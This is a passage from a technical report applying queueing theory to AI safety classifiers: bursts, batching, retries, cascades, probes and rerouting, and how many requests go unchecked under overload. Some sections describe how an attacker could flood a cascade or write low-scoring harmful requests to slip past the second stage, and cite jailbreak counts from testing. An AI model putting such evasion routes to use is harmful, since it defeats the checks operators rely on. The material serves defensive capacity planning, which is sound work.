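The formulas' main assumptions all fail to some extent for a safety classifier, and the errors don't all go in the same direction. Requests to language models come in bursts, graphics processors check many requests together instead of in separate slots, and clients often resend requests the service has refused.

### Bursts

Erlang-B and M/M/c/K both assume Poisson arrivals at a steady average rate. This is realistic when a service has many independent users, none of whom sends a large share of the requests. Language-model services often have a few very large customers. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 3.54 billion requests to models on Alibaba's cloud. For one small model, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests, so a single client could noticeably raise the total request rate by starting a large job.

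The coefficient of variation, a common measure of burstiness, is the standard deviation of the gaps between requests divided by the mean gap. It is 0 for evenly spaced requests, 1 for Poisson arrivals and higher for bursty ones. Xiang and colleagues often, but not always, found values above 1. Traffic to the largest model was bursty on Monday and Tuesday and steady by Thursday. For one reasoning model, the value stayed near or below 1 for most of the day. That model's traffic was also less concentrated, with the ten largest of its 25,913 clients sending only half of the requests.

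*A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) examined more recent data, covering 6.12 billion requests to a commercial platform over the year to April 2026. Traffic to most models was similarly bursty, and busy periods tended to persist. When a user sent several requests to the same model, about half came within 100 ms of the one before, so a 100 ms check of the earlier request would often still be running when the next one arrived.

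*FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of an hour's requests that arrived in the busiest 5% of seconds. It was about 9.5% for the steadiest group of models and at times reached 15–18% for small models. Poisson arrivals at a steady 80 requests a second would give about 6%.

These traces record requests to main models, not to safety classifiers. An input check that runs once per request has the same arrival pattern, but other checks may be burstier. An agent can call several tools at once, and a service that splits a long prompt into chunks, as Cloudflare does, sends its classifier several requests together.

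Suppose the example classifier receives 20 prompts a second at random times, each split into four chunks. It still gets 80 requests a second and each check takes 100 ms on average, so the offered load remains 8 erlangs. The table compares this case with steady Poisson arrivals, and with a rate that alternates between 40 and 120 requests a second, staying at each rate for several minutes.

| Arrivals, averaging 80 a second | Blocked with no queue | Blocked with 10 waiting places | Blocked with 100 waiting places |
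| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single requests at a steady rate | 12.2% | 0.9% | almost none |
| Groups of four at a steady rate | 26.4% | 6.8% | almost none |
| Single requests, alternating between 40 and 120 a second | 22.8% | 13.5% | 12.5% |

When there is no queue, group arrivals more than double blocking, because a group of four needs four free slots at once. An even larger share of whole prompts is affected, with 44% having at least one chunk that the classifier never checks. However, all ten slots are busy only 9.4% of the time, compared with 12.2% for single arrivals. An operator who used this figure as the share of requests blocked, which works for Poisson arrivals, would wrongly conclude that blocking had fallen.

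A queue copes well with requests that arrive in groups but badly with long busy periods. While the rate is 120 a second, a hundred waiting places fill within seconds, and the classifier then turns away one request in six. The capacity left unused when the rate is 40 a second can't make up for this. An operator who put the average rate into the M/M/c/K formula would expect ten waiting places to reduce blocking to 0.9%, but the true figure would be about fifteen times higher.

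Daily cycles cause the same error over a longer period. Xiang and colleagues found that traffic peaked in the afternoon and fell sharply in the early morning, and Nixon and colleagues found daily and weekly cycles throughout their year of data. Zhang and colleagues saw no pronounced daily cycle in request volume on a platform with customers around the world, so the strength of the cycle depends on who the users are. Using the rate from the busiest hour removes most of the error from daily cycles but not the error from shorter bursts.

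The effect on planning can be large. Xiang and colleagues estimated how many copies of a language model they would need to meet a set of response-time targets. They tested a single copy with artificial traffic that matched the real traffic's overall statistics but not the behaviour of individual clients, and estimated that they would need 12 copies. When they built the artificial traffic client by client, they estimated 25. The real traffic needed 24.

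Assuming Poisson arrivals can still be useful. Ramani and Tantawi (2026), in *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling*, keep the assumption although they cite a 213-day trace of Azure OpenAI traffic whose burstiness changed sharply from one 20-minute window to the next. The average rate is the only arrival statistic that is easy to measure continuously, and a simple formula lets software compare many possible server counts quickly. They also know that bursts make real waits longer than predicted, especially near capacity, so an operator can allow a safety margin, although the formula doesn't give its size.

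### Requests that come at the same time

Requests that have a common cause can arrive in bursts, as they did in the drone simulations by Ramesh and Thomas. In the hardest scenario, ten drones flew at a time, and a drone took 3.39 times as long to return and recharge as it could spend flying. This gives an offered load of 33.9 erlangs, for which Erlang-B requires 46 spares to keep blocking below 1%. But the drones took off together and flew routes of similar length, so their batteries ran low at about the same time. As many as 16 replacement requests could come within five minutes, and 95% of the shortages occurred in the busiest tenth of five-minute windows.

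Ramesh and Thomas instead chose the number of spares by working out how many drones could be recharging at once in the worst case, then adding enough to replace every active drone. This gave 50 spares, and the four extra drones raised the share of successful missions from 69.9% to 99.8%.

The 69.9% mission success rate doesn't prove that bunching raised the blocking rate. A mission needed about 52 replacements, and if each had independently had a 1% chance of going unmet, the success rate would have been lower, at 59% (the paper gives 44%, which appears to be a miscalculation). The timing of the shortages is stronger evidence that bunching mattered, although any system is most likely to run short when it is busiest.

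Erlang-B also overestimated the number of spares needed. In the easiest scenario, with two active drones, its estimate was six spares, but two were enough in all 1,000 trials. The formula assumes Poisson arrivals, which have no upper limit, but two drones can make only a few requests at once. When requests follow a schedule, planning for the worst case may work better than using a random model.

Requests from different AI users can also have a common cause. Nixon and colleagues found that most users of one popular model became active in the same part of the month, and that requests from different users clustered together. They suggest that related accounts or coordinated applications may explain this. They also attribute some regular patterns to scheduled jobs. If many customers schedule their jobs for midnight, adding customers raises the midnight peak instead of smoothing it out.

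The formulas also assume that a request's timing is unrelated to how full the classifier is, so every request has the same chance of being blocked. But people can choose when to send requests, and their timing may depend on the request's purpose. Harmful requests may therefore go unscreened more or less often than average.

### Batches instead of slots

Erlang's model assumes that each of its c slots works at the same speed however many others are busy. This suits telephone lines, but a graphics processor checks several requests together in a batch. It loads the classifier's weights from memory once for the whole batch, so although a larger batch takes longer, the time per request falls.

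Inoue (2019), in *Queueing Analysis of GPU-Based Inference Servers with Dynamic Batching*, models this with a fixed time for each batch plus a time for each request in it:

batch time = τ₀ + αb

where b is the number of requests in the batch. Published measurements for an image classifier on an Nvidia V100 processor fit this closely, with τ₀ at 1.9 ms and α at 0.14 ms. The processor handled 476 images a second one at a time and 6,275 in batches of 128. An operator who timed single images and assumed one slot would therefore underestimate its capacity by a factor of thirteen, and the formulas would predict far too much blocking.

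A model with fixed slots can give the wrong delay even when its capacity is right. In Inoue's model, whenever the processor finishes a batch, it puts every waiting request into the next one. Suppose τ₀ is 90 ms and α is 10 ms. A single check then takes 100 ms, and the processor can complete at most 1/α = 100 checks a second. Both figures match the ten-slot example, but the mean time from arrival to verdict is very different.

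| Requests a second | Ten slots with an unlimited queue | One processor with batches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 100 ms | 240 ms |
| 80 | 120 ms | 710 ms |

At 80 requests a second, the average batch holds 36 requests and takes 450 ms. A new request waits for the current batch to finish and then for its own. An operator who measured only the time for a single check and the maximum throughput couldn't tell that one of these two systems is six times slower than the other.

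Utilisation figures can also mislead, because a processor that is busy 99% of the time may be far from overload. At 40 requests a second, the processor has less than half the work it could handle, but it is busy almost all the time because it works in small, inefficient batches. As the load grows, the batches grow and the processor becomes more efficient.

Inoue's formula matched measured delays on two types of processor except near their limits. One of them, a low-power Nvidia T4, automatically slowed down under heavy load to limit its electricity use. Testing a processor like this at moderate load would overestimate its capacity in an overload.

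Language model servers usually use continuous batching, in which a request can join or leave the batch after each pass. Ramani and Tantawi model this by letting the rate at which requests finish depend on the number in progress. If a request takes τ(i) seconds when i are in progress, the server finishes i/τ(i) requests a second. This rate replaces n·μ in Erlang's model, and the rest of the derivation is unchanged. The rate stops rising when the batch reaches its maximum size B, so the server can keep up only if the arrival rate is below B/τ(B).

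Their measurements also suggest that batching helps most with short prompts. For an eight-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia H100 processor, they estimate a fixed 6.7 ms per pass plus 0.02 ms per token. A 100-token prompt read alone would take about 9 ms, so the processor could read at most about 115 such prompts a second one at a time, but nearly 500 in large batches. A 4,000-token prompt would take 87 ms, nearly all of it spent on the tokens, so batching would raise the maximum rate by only about 8%. A classifier that mostly reads long documents therefore behaves more like a single slot than one that reads short prompts does.

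Published check times are hard to use because they depend on load. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) reports that a small safety classifier running on one processor completed 193.6 requests a second with a median time of 480 ms. Multiplying the two gives 93, which by Little's law is roughly the number of requests in the system, including any that were waiting. The largest batch held only 64 requests, so 93 should not be read as the offered load in erlangs. The time for a single check would be shorter than 480 ms.

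Memory limits can reduce capacity further. A language model stores intermediate results for each request in progress, and these take up more space as it generates text. *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026) shows that a server can accept requests that fit in memory at first but later outgrow it. The server then evicts some of them, and near capacity one eviction can lead to others and reduce the number of requests completed. This could affect a classifier that writes out its reasoning or monitors a long response, but probably matters less for one that reads a short prompt and gives a one-word verdict.

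For these reasons, μ isn't a fixed property of a classifier. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Stability Analysis of LLM Inference* (2026) defines it for a whole server, as the highest average number of requests the server can complete each second if it never runs out of work. It is hard to calculate exactly because memory use keeps changing, but an operator can estimate it by overloading the classifier with typical requests and counting how many it finishes each second.

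### Uneven check times

Erlang-B uses only the mean of the check times, but the formulas for waiting assume that check times are exponentially distributed. This is a reasonable approximation for some small classifiers. In an exponential distribution, 90% of checks finish within 3.3 times the median and 99% within 6.6 times. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports a median of 19 to 25 ms and a 90th percentile of 57 to 61 ms for a classifier in commercial use, a ratio between two and a little over three. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) reports a median of 41 ms and a 99th percentile of 326 ms for one version of its classifier, a ratio of eight, so its slowest checks take somewhat longer than an exponential distribution would predict.

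Checks that last as long as a response may also fit the assumption of exponentially distributed durations. Xiang and colleagues found that response lengths were close to exponentially distributed for most non-reasoning models. Responses from reasoning models were longer and more variable, so checks on those would fit less well.

Long prompts are a greater problem. Prompts in Nixon and colleagues' data ranged from about 100 to 100,000 tokens. Suppose 99% of checks take 50 ms and the other 1% take about five seconds. The mean is still 100 ms, but for a single slot with a queue, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives a mean wait thirteen times as long as with exponential check times. A few very long prompts can therefore make the predicted wait far too low, but they don't affect the blocking formula.

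The classifier in *Persona Guardrail* prevents this by rejecting prompts above a maximum length before they reach the processor, which affects 2.1% of traffic. Those prompts use no capacity, but they also go unchecked, so the operator has to decide what to do with them even when there is no overload. At 80 requests a second, 1.7 a second would go unchecked for this reason, more than the 0.7 a second in the basic example with ten waiting places.

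The mean check time can change during the day. In one workload that Xiang and colleagues studied, the average prompt was 1.63 times as long at some times of day as at others. If check times rose by the same factor, blocking with normal traffic and no queue would rise from 12% to 34%.

Changing the classifier can have an even larger effect. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes a classifier that writes one argument that the prompt is safe and one that it is unsafe, then weighs them before deciding. On the same processor, it handled about 1.5 prompts a second, compared with 15 for a version that didn't reason. An operator who switched from that version to the reasoning one without adding hardware would have about a tenth of the previous capacity.

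Erlang-B tolerates uneven check times only if they are independent of each other and of the arrivals. Xiang and colleagues found that average request length changed with the request rate, probably because bursts often came from a few clients whose requests differed from the rest. If a client sends a burst of long documents, the request rate and check times rise together, and blocking will be higher than the formula predicts from their averages.

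### Retries

In Erlang's model, a blocked request never returns. In practice, software often retries automatically, and a person who sees an error may try again. These retries add to the load, which leads to more refusals and more retries.

Retries can do more good than harm in normal traffic. Suppose the example classifier has no queue and each request gets up to three attempts, far enough apart that retries look like new arrivals. At 80 new requests a second, the classifier receives about 102 attempts a second and refuses 22% of them. A request goes unchecked only if all three attempts fail, which happens to 0.22³, or 1.1%, of requests. Erlang-B with the original arrival rate gives 12.2%, which is too low for the share of attempts refused and far too high for the share of requests left unchecked. The gap between attempts matters because the classifier typically stays full for about 10 ms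 at a time, so a retry after 1 ms would probably fail too.

In a sustained overload, retries achieve almost nothing. Tavori, Bremler-Barr and colleagues (2025), in *RetryGuard*, model a service that forwards requests to another with too little capacity. Let r be the share of attempts refused and k the number of attempts allowed. A request finally fails if all k attempts fail, so the share of requests that succeed is 1 − rᵏ. If the overloaded service always works at full capacity, the share that succeeds must also equal capacity divided by the rate of new requests, or 1/ρ. This gives

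rᵏ = 1 − 1/ρ

The left side is the share of requests that never succeed, and the right side doesn't contain k, so allowing more attempts doesn't increase the share that succeed. The table shows the result for the example classifier at 120 new requests a second, assuming it has enough waiting room to stay busy.

| Attempts allowed | Attempts a second | Attempts refused | Requests never checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
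| 1 | 120 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 222 | 55% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 332 | 70% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 610 | 84% | 16.7% |

A classifier that can handle 100 requests a second would need only 20% more capacity to meet the average demand, even though 610 attempts arrive each second, because most of them are repeats. An operator who counted every attempt might conclude that it needed six times the capacity. To estimate demand correctly, the operator has to recognise repeated attempts at the same request and count them once.

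RetryGuard is a program that turns retries off during long overloads. If the share of refusals stays above a threshold for a set time, it stops a service from retrying but lets new requests through, and it allows retries again once refusals fall. Tavori and colleagues tested it on an Amazon application that wrote to a database too slow to keep up. Compared with Amazon's older retry settings, RetryGuard reduced retries from 2.09 to 0.05 per request and failures from 19.8% to 18.8% of requests, at about a tenth of the cost.

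In a second test, on a web application that automatically added copies of its services when demand rose, RetryGuard reduced the peak number of copies from 616 to 209 and the share of requests refused from 5% to 4%. Neither test involved a safety classifier, but the result in the model depends only on limited capacity and repeated attempts. The small falls in failures also suggest that retries used a little capacity, an effect the model ignores.

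Turning retries off too readily can cause avoidable refusals. Tavori and colleagues found that a faster-reacting version of RetryGuard removed over 90% of unnecessary retries in a mild overload but raised refusals under normal load from 1.0% to 5.3%. It sometimes treated a random peak, when a retry would probably have succeeded, as the start of an overload.

People can take much longer than software to try again. In *Due Process on Hold*, Daw, Pache and Zhou (2026) studied Missouri's call centres for food assistance, where applicants had to complete an interview and had no other provider. On average, 54.5% of calls ended with the caller giving up, and one applicant called ten times in three days. They found that the number of calls on a given day was related to the number one or two days earlier and about a week earlier. Erlang-A treats callers who hang up as gone for good, so they conclude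 that it recommends too few staff for such a service.

Retries also make the load depend on whether the service refuses requests or passes them unscreened. A refused request may return several times, whereas one that is passed won't come back. A service that fails closed therefore has to plan for more attempts than one that fails open with the same users.

### What still holds, and what needs measuring

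In a sustained overload, at least 1 − 1/ρ of requests still go unchecked when there are bursts, batches and retries, because this minimum depends only on the rate of new requests and the rate at which the classifier can complete checks. The batched processor above can complete 100 checks a second, so at 120 new requests a second it leaves at least one in six unchecked, as do ten separate slots.

To use this limit, an operator has to measure capacity under overload, with a realistic mix of lengths. If the processor slows down or runs short of memory and completes only 90 checks a second, the minimum share of requests turned away rises from 16.7% to 25%. The operator should also calculate the limit separately for each long busy period. If traffic alternates between 40 and 120 requests a second, the average is below capacity, so the minimum for the whole day is zero. A classifier with a hundred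 waiting places still turns away 12.5% of the day's requests, all of them in the busy periods.

The share of requests blocked, the length of waits and the number of timeouts depend on details that the formulas leave out. Versions of the loss model that Ramesh and Thomas cite allow for changing arrival rates or for requests that aren't independent, but they still assume slots rather than batches. Ramani and Tantawi's model is designed for batches, and it predicted the average time to a language model's first word with an error of about 14–16%. But they left out the runs closest to capacity, where accuracy matters most, and the model has no steady state in an overload.

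For these quantities, an operator can record real traffic and replay it against the classifier or a simulation of it, keeping the original timing and lengths. Replaying it faster simulates higher demand, but also shortens the pauses between a user's messages. When Xiang and colleagues sped up recorded conversations, the traffic became much burstier than the original. Adding more conversations with their pauses unchanged made it slightly steadier. Two tests with the same average rate could therefore give very different estimates of how many requests would go unchecked.

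## How can a system avoid the choice between passing, refusing and delaying?

An operator can reduce overflow by sending fewer requests to the classifier, shortening each check or adding slots, which leaves fewer requests to pass, refuse or delay. The operator can also choose which requests get the slots, or send unchecked requests to a model that can do less damage.

### Limit what the main model starts

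Erlang's model assumes that requests arrive at the same rate no matter how many checks are in progress. Output checks may behave differently, because the main model can write only a limited number of responses at once. While a response is being held for a check, the model adds no new text to it, so new checks arrive more slowly as the classifier fills.

The Norwegian telephone engineer Tore Engset solved this case for exchanges with a limited number of callers. Let N be the most responses the main model can have in progress, and γ the rate at which each one, while writing, produces text that needs a check. If n responses are with the classifier, the other N − n are writing, so checks arrive at a rate of (N − n)γ. Balancing rises against falls, as in Erlang's model, gives

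(N − n + 1)γ·p(n − 1) = nμ·p(n)

A response that needs a check competes only with the other N − 1. Let Z(n) be the number of ways to choose n responses from those N − 1, and let b = γ/μ. The share of requests blocked is then

Z(c)·b^c / (Z(0) + Z(1)·b + … + Z(c)·b^c)

When N ≤ c, you cannot choose c responses from N − 1, so Z(c) is zero and the classifier never blocks a request, however long the checks take.

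The table shows the result for ten slots. The load would be 8 erlangs in every row if the classifier blocked nothing. With 20 responses, for example, each is generated for 150 ms on average and then needs a 100 ms check.

| Most responses at once | Requests blocked |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 |
| 11 | 4.1% |
| 12 | 6.4% |
| 15 | 9.3% |
| 20 | 10.7% |
| 40 | 11.7% |
| Unlimited | 12.2% |

The limit makes much difference only when it is close to the number of slots. A limit of twice the number of slots reduces blocking by only 1.5 percentage points compared with no limit.

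Giving every response its own slot leaves most slots idle if checks are short. Suppose the main model writes 1,000 responses at once, each lasting ten seconds and followed by one 100 ms check. About ten checks are in progress at a typical moment, so 18 slots would keep blocking below 1%, but guaranteeing no blocking requires 1,000. The guarantee requires far fewer extra slots if the classifier runs throughout each response, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does, because each response then occupies a slot the whole time anyway.

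A queue can provide the same guarantee with fewer slots. If at most 30 responses are in progress, a classifier with ten slots and 20 waiting places can never be full when a request arrives. With 150 ms of writing between checks, 30 responses generate about 99 checks a second, with a mean wait of 54 ms. They would generate 120 a second if none had to wait, but the main model can't continue a response while its check is waiting.

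The main model therefore finishes fewer responses, and the service has to turn some users away or make them wait before the model starts. The limit makes refusals happen earlier, but in a sustained overload the service must still refuse at least one request in six.

If the service refuses excess requests on arrival, the main model wastes no work on responses that would be discarded, and nothing reaches the user unscreened. For agents, the service can admit or refuse whole tasks. If three tasks arrive each second and each needs forty checks, the load is 120 checks a second. Refusing one task in six cuts the load to 100 and lets the other tasks run to the end. If the service instead refused one tool call in six at random, nearly every task would have at least one call refused.

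The guarantee fails if one response can need several checks at once, as when an agent calls tools in parallel. It also fails if other products share the classifier, or if a check keeps running after the calling software has timed out. A limit on the main model doesn't protect an input check either, because that check runs before the main model does.

Refused users may also retry. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, retries overload errors and other temporary failures up to ten times, with growing delays between attempts. If every client did the same, 120 new requests a second could become about 665 attempts a second, by the retry formula given earlier. Refusing an attempt takes much less work than checking it, but the system's entry point still has to handle that many.

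An operator can also limit demand before any request arrives. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it expected demand to be high and hard to predict. It gave full access to customers who pay by use, but planned to include the model in subscriptions for only two weeks, then remove it until there was enough capacity to bring it back.

### Check most requests cheaply

A two-stage classifier, often called a cascade, runs a fast check on every request and a slower, more accurate one on the requests that the first stage flags as suspicious. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 system by Viola and Jones for detecting objects in images, in which a first layer that needed little computation quickly rejected most candidates.

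If the first stage forwards a share f of λ requests a second, the second stage receives fλ. With mean check times of s₁ and s₂, the total load is

λ(s₁ + f·s₂)

A single-stage classifier has a load of λs₂, so a cascade reduces the load only if s₁/s₂ is less than 1 − f.

In heavy traffic, the example classifier has a load of 12 erlangs. Suppose a new first stage takes a third as long as the full check and forwards 10% of requests. The load is then 4 erlangs from the first stage and 1.2 from the second, or 5.2 in total. If a forwarded request keeps its slot for the second check, the cascade is equivalent to a classifier with a shorter average check time, and Erlang-B applies directly. Ten slots then block 2.2% of requests, compared with 30.2% without the first stage.

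These proportions come from the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, in which the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and forwarded about 10% of traffic. The first stage accounted for about 77% of the total compute, which is also 4 divided by 5.2. The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier it replaced. A newer model and more efficient software had already cut the second stage's compute by a factor of three, so the cascade itself contributed a factor of only about 1.8.

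Cunningham and colleagues' final system replaces the first stage with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model computes internally. They estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about eight billion for a separate small classifier with four billion parameters. In a month-long trial on real requests, in which the verdicts didn't affect users, the probe forwarded 5.5% of traffic.

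| System | Computing cost (older pair of classifiers = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Production requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings are large and the measured protection didn't get worse, but the jailbreak counts are too small to rank the systems precisely. If the last system were as easy to break as the two-stage cascade, 198,000 attempts would have produced 1.7 serious jailbreaks on average, so finding only one is weak evidence that the last system is safer. Expert testers outside the bounty programme also found attacks on the two-stage cascade that worked across many questions.

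According to Anthropic, the final system adds about 1% to the computation needed for Claude Opus 4 traffic. Claude Opus 5 similarly uses a probe that reads every request, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A post on Anthropic's alignment research blog describes another way to reuse the main model's computation. Its best method needs as much computation as one extra layer of the model, and detected slightly more on test data than a separate classifier that added about 25% to computation. According to the post, attackers who adapt to the method might succeed more often than the test data suggest.

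A probe takes no slots of its own, so there is no separate first stage to overload. If the probe sends 5.5% of requests to the second stage, that stage in the example receives 6.6 requests a second instead of 120, a load of 0.66 erlangs. With four slots, it would block only 0.4% of them. But a company that rents a model from another firm usually can't see the model's internal numbers, so it would need a separate first stage.

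The cascade also changes the decision about overflow. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the probe forwards nearly all of the harmful ones, about 1.8% of forwarded requests are harmful, so their break-even ratio is 54 instead of 999. An operator for whom a harmful response is 500 times as bad as a needless refusal should pass an ordinary unchecked request but refuse one that the probe has forwarded. Even if the second stage failed completely, this policy would refuse only 5.5% of traffic.

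#### When a cascade fails

If the first stage misses a harmful request, the second stage never checks it. *WebOverlay* (2026) shows how serious this can be. It tested a lightweight image detector as the first stage of a system for finding pop-ups that cover web pages.

| Pages forwarded | Overlays that reach the second stage |
| --- | --- |
| 98.9% | 100% |
| 88.6% | 95.0% |
| 74.7% | 86.4% |
| 46.7% | 69.0% |
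| 36.4% | 60.2% |

With a first stage this weak, the example classifier could bring a load of 120 requests a second below capacity by forwarding only 74.7% of them, or about 90 a second, but it would miss 13.6% of the harmful requests. Without a first stage, a service that had a long queue and passed its overflow would leave 16.7% of the harmful requests unchecked. The gain is small, and it disappears if the first stage needs much capacity of its own. *WebOverlay* recommends the cascade only as a fallback for peak load, when cost matters more than completeness.

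A first stage can also forward too many inputs. In the cascade in *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026), 53.4% of images went on to the second stage, and computing time fell by only 5.1%. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tests a safety cascade that forwards requests whose scores fall within a margin around the cut-off. With a wider margin, the cascade sends more requests to the slower stage and misses fewer harmful ones. For toxic content, the wider margin and an unusually low cut-off together sent most samples to the last stage, and the time per check rose from 58.6 to 74.5 ms.

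An attacker can deliberately raise f, the share of requests forwarded. In the earlier flood, 40 extra requests a second arrive on top of 80 normal ones. If all 40 look suspicious enough to forward, f rises from 10% to 40%. With the total still at 120 requests a second, the load rises from 5.2 to 8.8 erlangs and blocking from 2.2% to 15.9%. Above 50%, the ten slots can't keep up. Planning the second stage around the usual f therefore gives little protection against this kind of flood.

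### Send requests to a weaker model

If a request might be dangerous for a very capable model to answer, the service can send it to a less capable one. Anthropic did this with Fable 5. When its classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

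The rules have since become more detailed. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which also covers the newer Fable 5.1 and 5.2, lists Opus 5 as the substitute for biology, chemistry and some AI development requests, and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity requests. The service blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning without offering a substitute. If users turn switching off, a blocked request pauses the conversation.

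A false alarm does much less harm when the system reroutes the question to another model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that the classifiers blocked. Counting those questions as failures cut the score to 55.56%. Over a broader set of tests, the two scores were nearly the same, 75.14% and 74.92%, because the classifiers rarely blocked anything outside the sensitive subjects.

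However, this system responds to flags, and an overloaded classifier produces none. Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* specifies that only a decline by a safety classifier triggers the switch. If the requested model is overloaded or the customer has exceeded a rate limit, the customer gets an error.

An operator could apply the same idea to overflow. In the earlier cost example, passing an unchecked request costs half a cent on average, and refusing it costs about one cent. Suppose a weaker model would do a tenth of the harm, and its poorer answers would cost users a tenth of a cent each. Rerouting a request to that model would then cost 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15 cents, less than passing or refusing it.

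Those two tenths are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. A weaker model may be much less useful for designing a weapon but just as able to write abuse or delete a file. In that case H hardly falls, and the operator has passed the request unscreened and given the user a worse answer. If the weaker model has its own safety classifier on the same hardware, rerouting doesn't reduce the load.

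The substitute model can also run out of capacity. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that if Opus 4.8 is overloaded or over its rate limit, the customer receives a refusal that includes the name of a model to try directly. Anthropic advises customers to arrange enough capacity for the refusals they expect, because otherwise "fallbacks degrade to refusals under load". A surge in traffic to the whole service could easily affect both models at once.

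Databricks' backup model, described earlier, reroutes the check instead of the request. Every request gets a verdict as long as the backup has free slots, so this is closer to adding capacity.

### Give the slots to the riskiest requests

If a fast first stage gives each request a risk score, the operator can save the slots for the highest scores and pass the rest, rather than leave blocking to chance. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) analyses how high the cut-off should be. The paper models people who review an AI system's decisions, but the mathematics also fits a slow second-stage classifier behind a fast first stage.

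In their model, tasks arrive at random, and each has a risk score s between 0 and 1. The system can act on the AI's decision at once, with an expected cost from errors that rises with s, or send the task to a queue for c reviewers. A review costs a fixed fee, and each task in the queue costs something for every minute it stays there. Let V(n) be the total expected future cost when n tasks are in review. The best policy sends a task to review if

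expected cost of errors ≥ review fee + V(n + 1) − V(n)

The last two terms together are the extra burden of having one more task in the queue, which falls mostly on later tasks. Since the left side rises with s, the rule is equivalent to sending tasks above a cut-off score to review.

Wang and Rachev's second theorem is that the cut-off rises with the backlog. When reviewers are idle, one more task delays nobody, so even mildly risky tasks are worth reviewing. As the queue grows, each added task causes more delay than the one before, so only riskier tasks are worth reviewing. One step of their proof is loose because it treats the lower of two convex functions as convex, which isn't true in general, but the result is standard for queues that can turn work away.

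Under the third theorem, the cut-off should fall when the AI becomes less reliable, provided the expected cost of errors rises by more than the value of a reviewer's time. During an attack on a safety layer, the two theorems imply opposite changes to the cut-off, because harmful requests are more common but the queue is also longer.

#### The capacity theorem

An organisation may not be willing to let the cut-off rise without limit. Suppose its safety policy requires a review of every task with a score above some level. The rate at which such tasks arrive, averaged over good and bad periods, is the mandatory load. Wang and Rachev's fourth theorem compares it with cμ, the most the reviewers can do:

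- If the mandatory load is below cμ, some policy obeys the safety limit and keeps the average queue finite.
- If it is above cμ, either the queue grows without limit or the policy breaks the safety limit.

The proof of the second part applies the argument behind the overload floor to only the requests that must have a check. In heavy traffic, the example classifier can finish 100 checks a second. If the operator's policy requires the full check for the riskiest 60% of 120 requests a second, the mandatory load is 72 a second, leaving room for up to 28 others. If it requires the check for 90%, the mandatory load is 108 a second, more than the classifier can finish, so no choice of cut-off will help. Wang and Rachev list two remedies for that case: adding reviewers and rejecting tasks before they enter the system.

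When the mandatory load fits, an operator who rations the full check still passes some requests without it, but only those the safety policy allows. Whether this is acceptable depends on the risk scores. An attacker who learns to write harmful requests that get low scores will avoid the second stage every time, whereas random blocking would have caught some of the attempts.

#### The simulation

Wang and Rachev simulate 10,000 minutes of content moderation. Ten tasks arrive each minute, most with low scores, and five reviewers each handle 1.2 a minute, for a total capacity of 6 (the paper gives 7.5, an arithmetic error). An error on a task with score s costs 50s² in normal periods and 100s² when the AI has become unreliable, which is a fifth of the time. A review costs 2, plus 0.5 for each minute the task is in review.

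| Policy | Average cost | Average number in review | Severe errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed cut-off | 58.37 | 0.22 | 40.85% |
| Cut-off that follows the backlog | 27.00 | 5.78 | 4.65% |
| Cut-off that follows backlog and reliability | 26.05 | 6.14 | 2.54% |

The fixed policy in this comparison barely used the reviewers, so reacting to the backlog may account for less of the saving than the apparent 97%. By Little's law, the fixed policy's average of 0.22 tasks in review means it sent about 0.26 tasks a minute to review, or fewer than 3% of tasks. The paper's text blames the fixed policy for "massive queues", but its table contradicts this.

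A fixed cut-off of 0.3 would have done far better. With the paper's own parameters, it sends 42% of tasks to review, or 4.2 a minute, which is well within capacity. The M/M/c formulas then give a total cost of about 23 a minute, made up of 12.5 for errors, 8.4 for reviews and 2.2 for time in review. Reviewing nothing would cost about 64. If the table gives costs per minute, as seems likely from the figure for the fixed policy, this simple rule beats even the policy labelled optimal in the paper, so something in the simulation must differ from its description. The theorems don't depend on the simulation, but the simulation's estimate of the savings from a moving cut-off isn't reliable.

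There is better evidence that the right cut-off depends on capacity. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies services such as hospital screening, where an algorithm flags people and encourages them to ask for an appointment. In one example, each of 100 people asks with probability 0.6 if flagged and 0.1 otherwise, and the service gives its places at random to those who ask. With 40 places, it should flag the 60 people at highest risk, because flagging fewer would leave places empty. With 10 places, it should flag only the 30 at highest risk, because flagging more would let lower-risk people take places from those who need them more.

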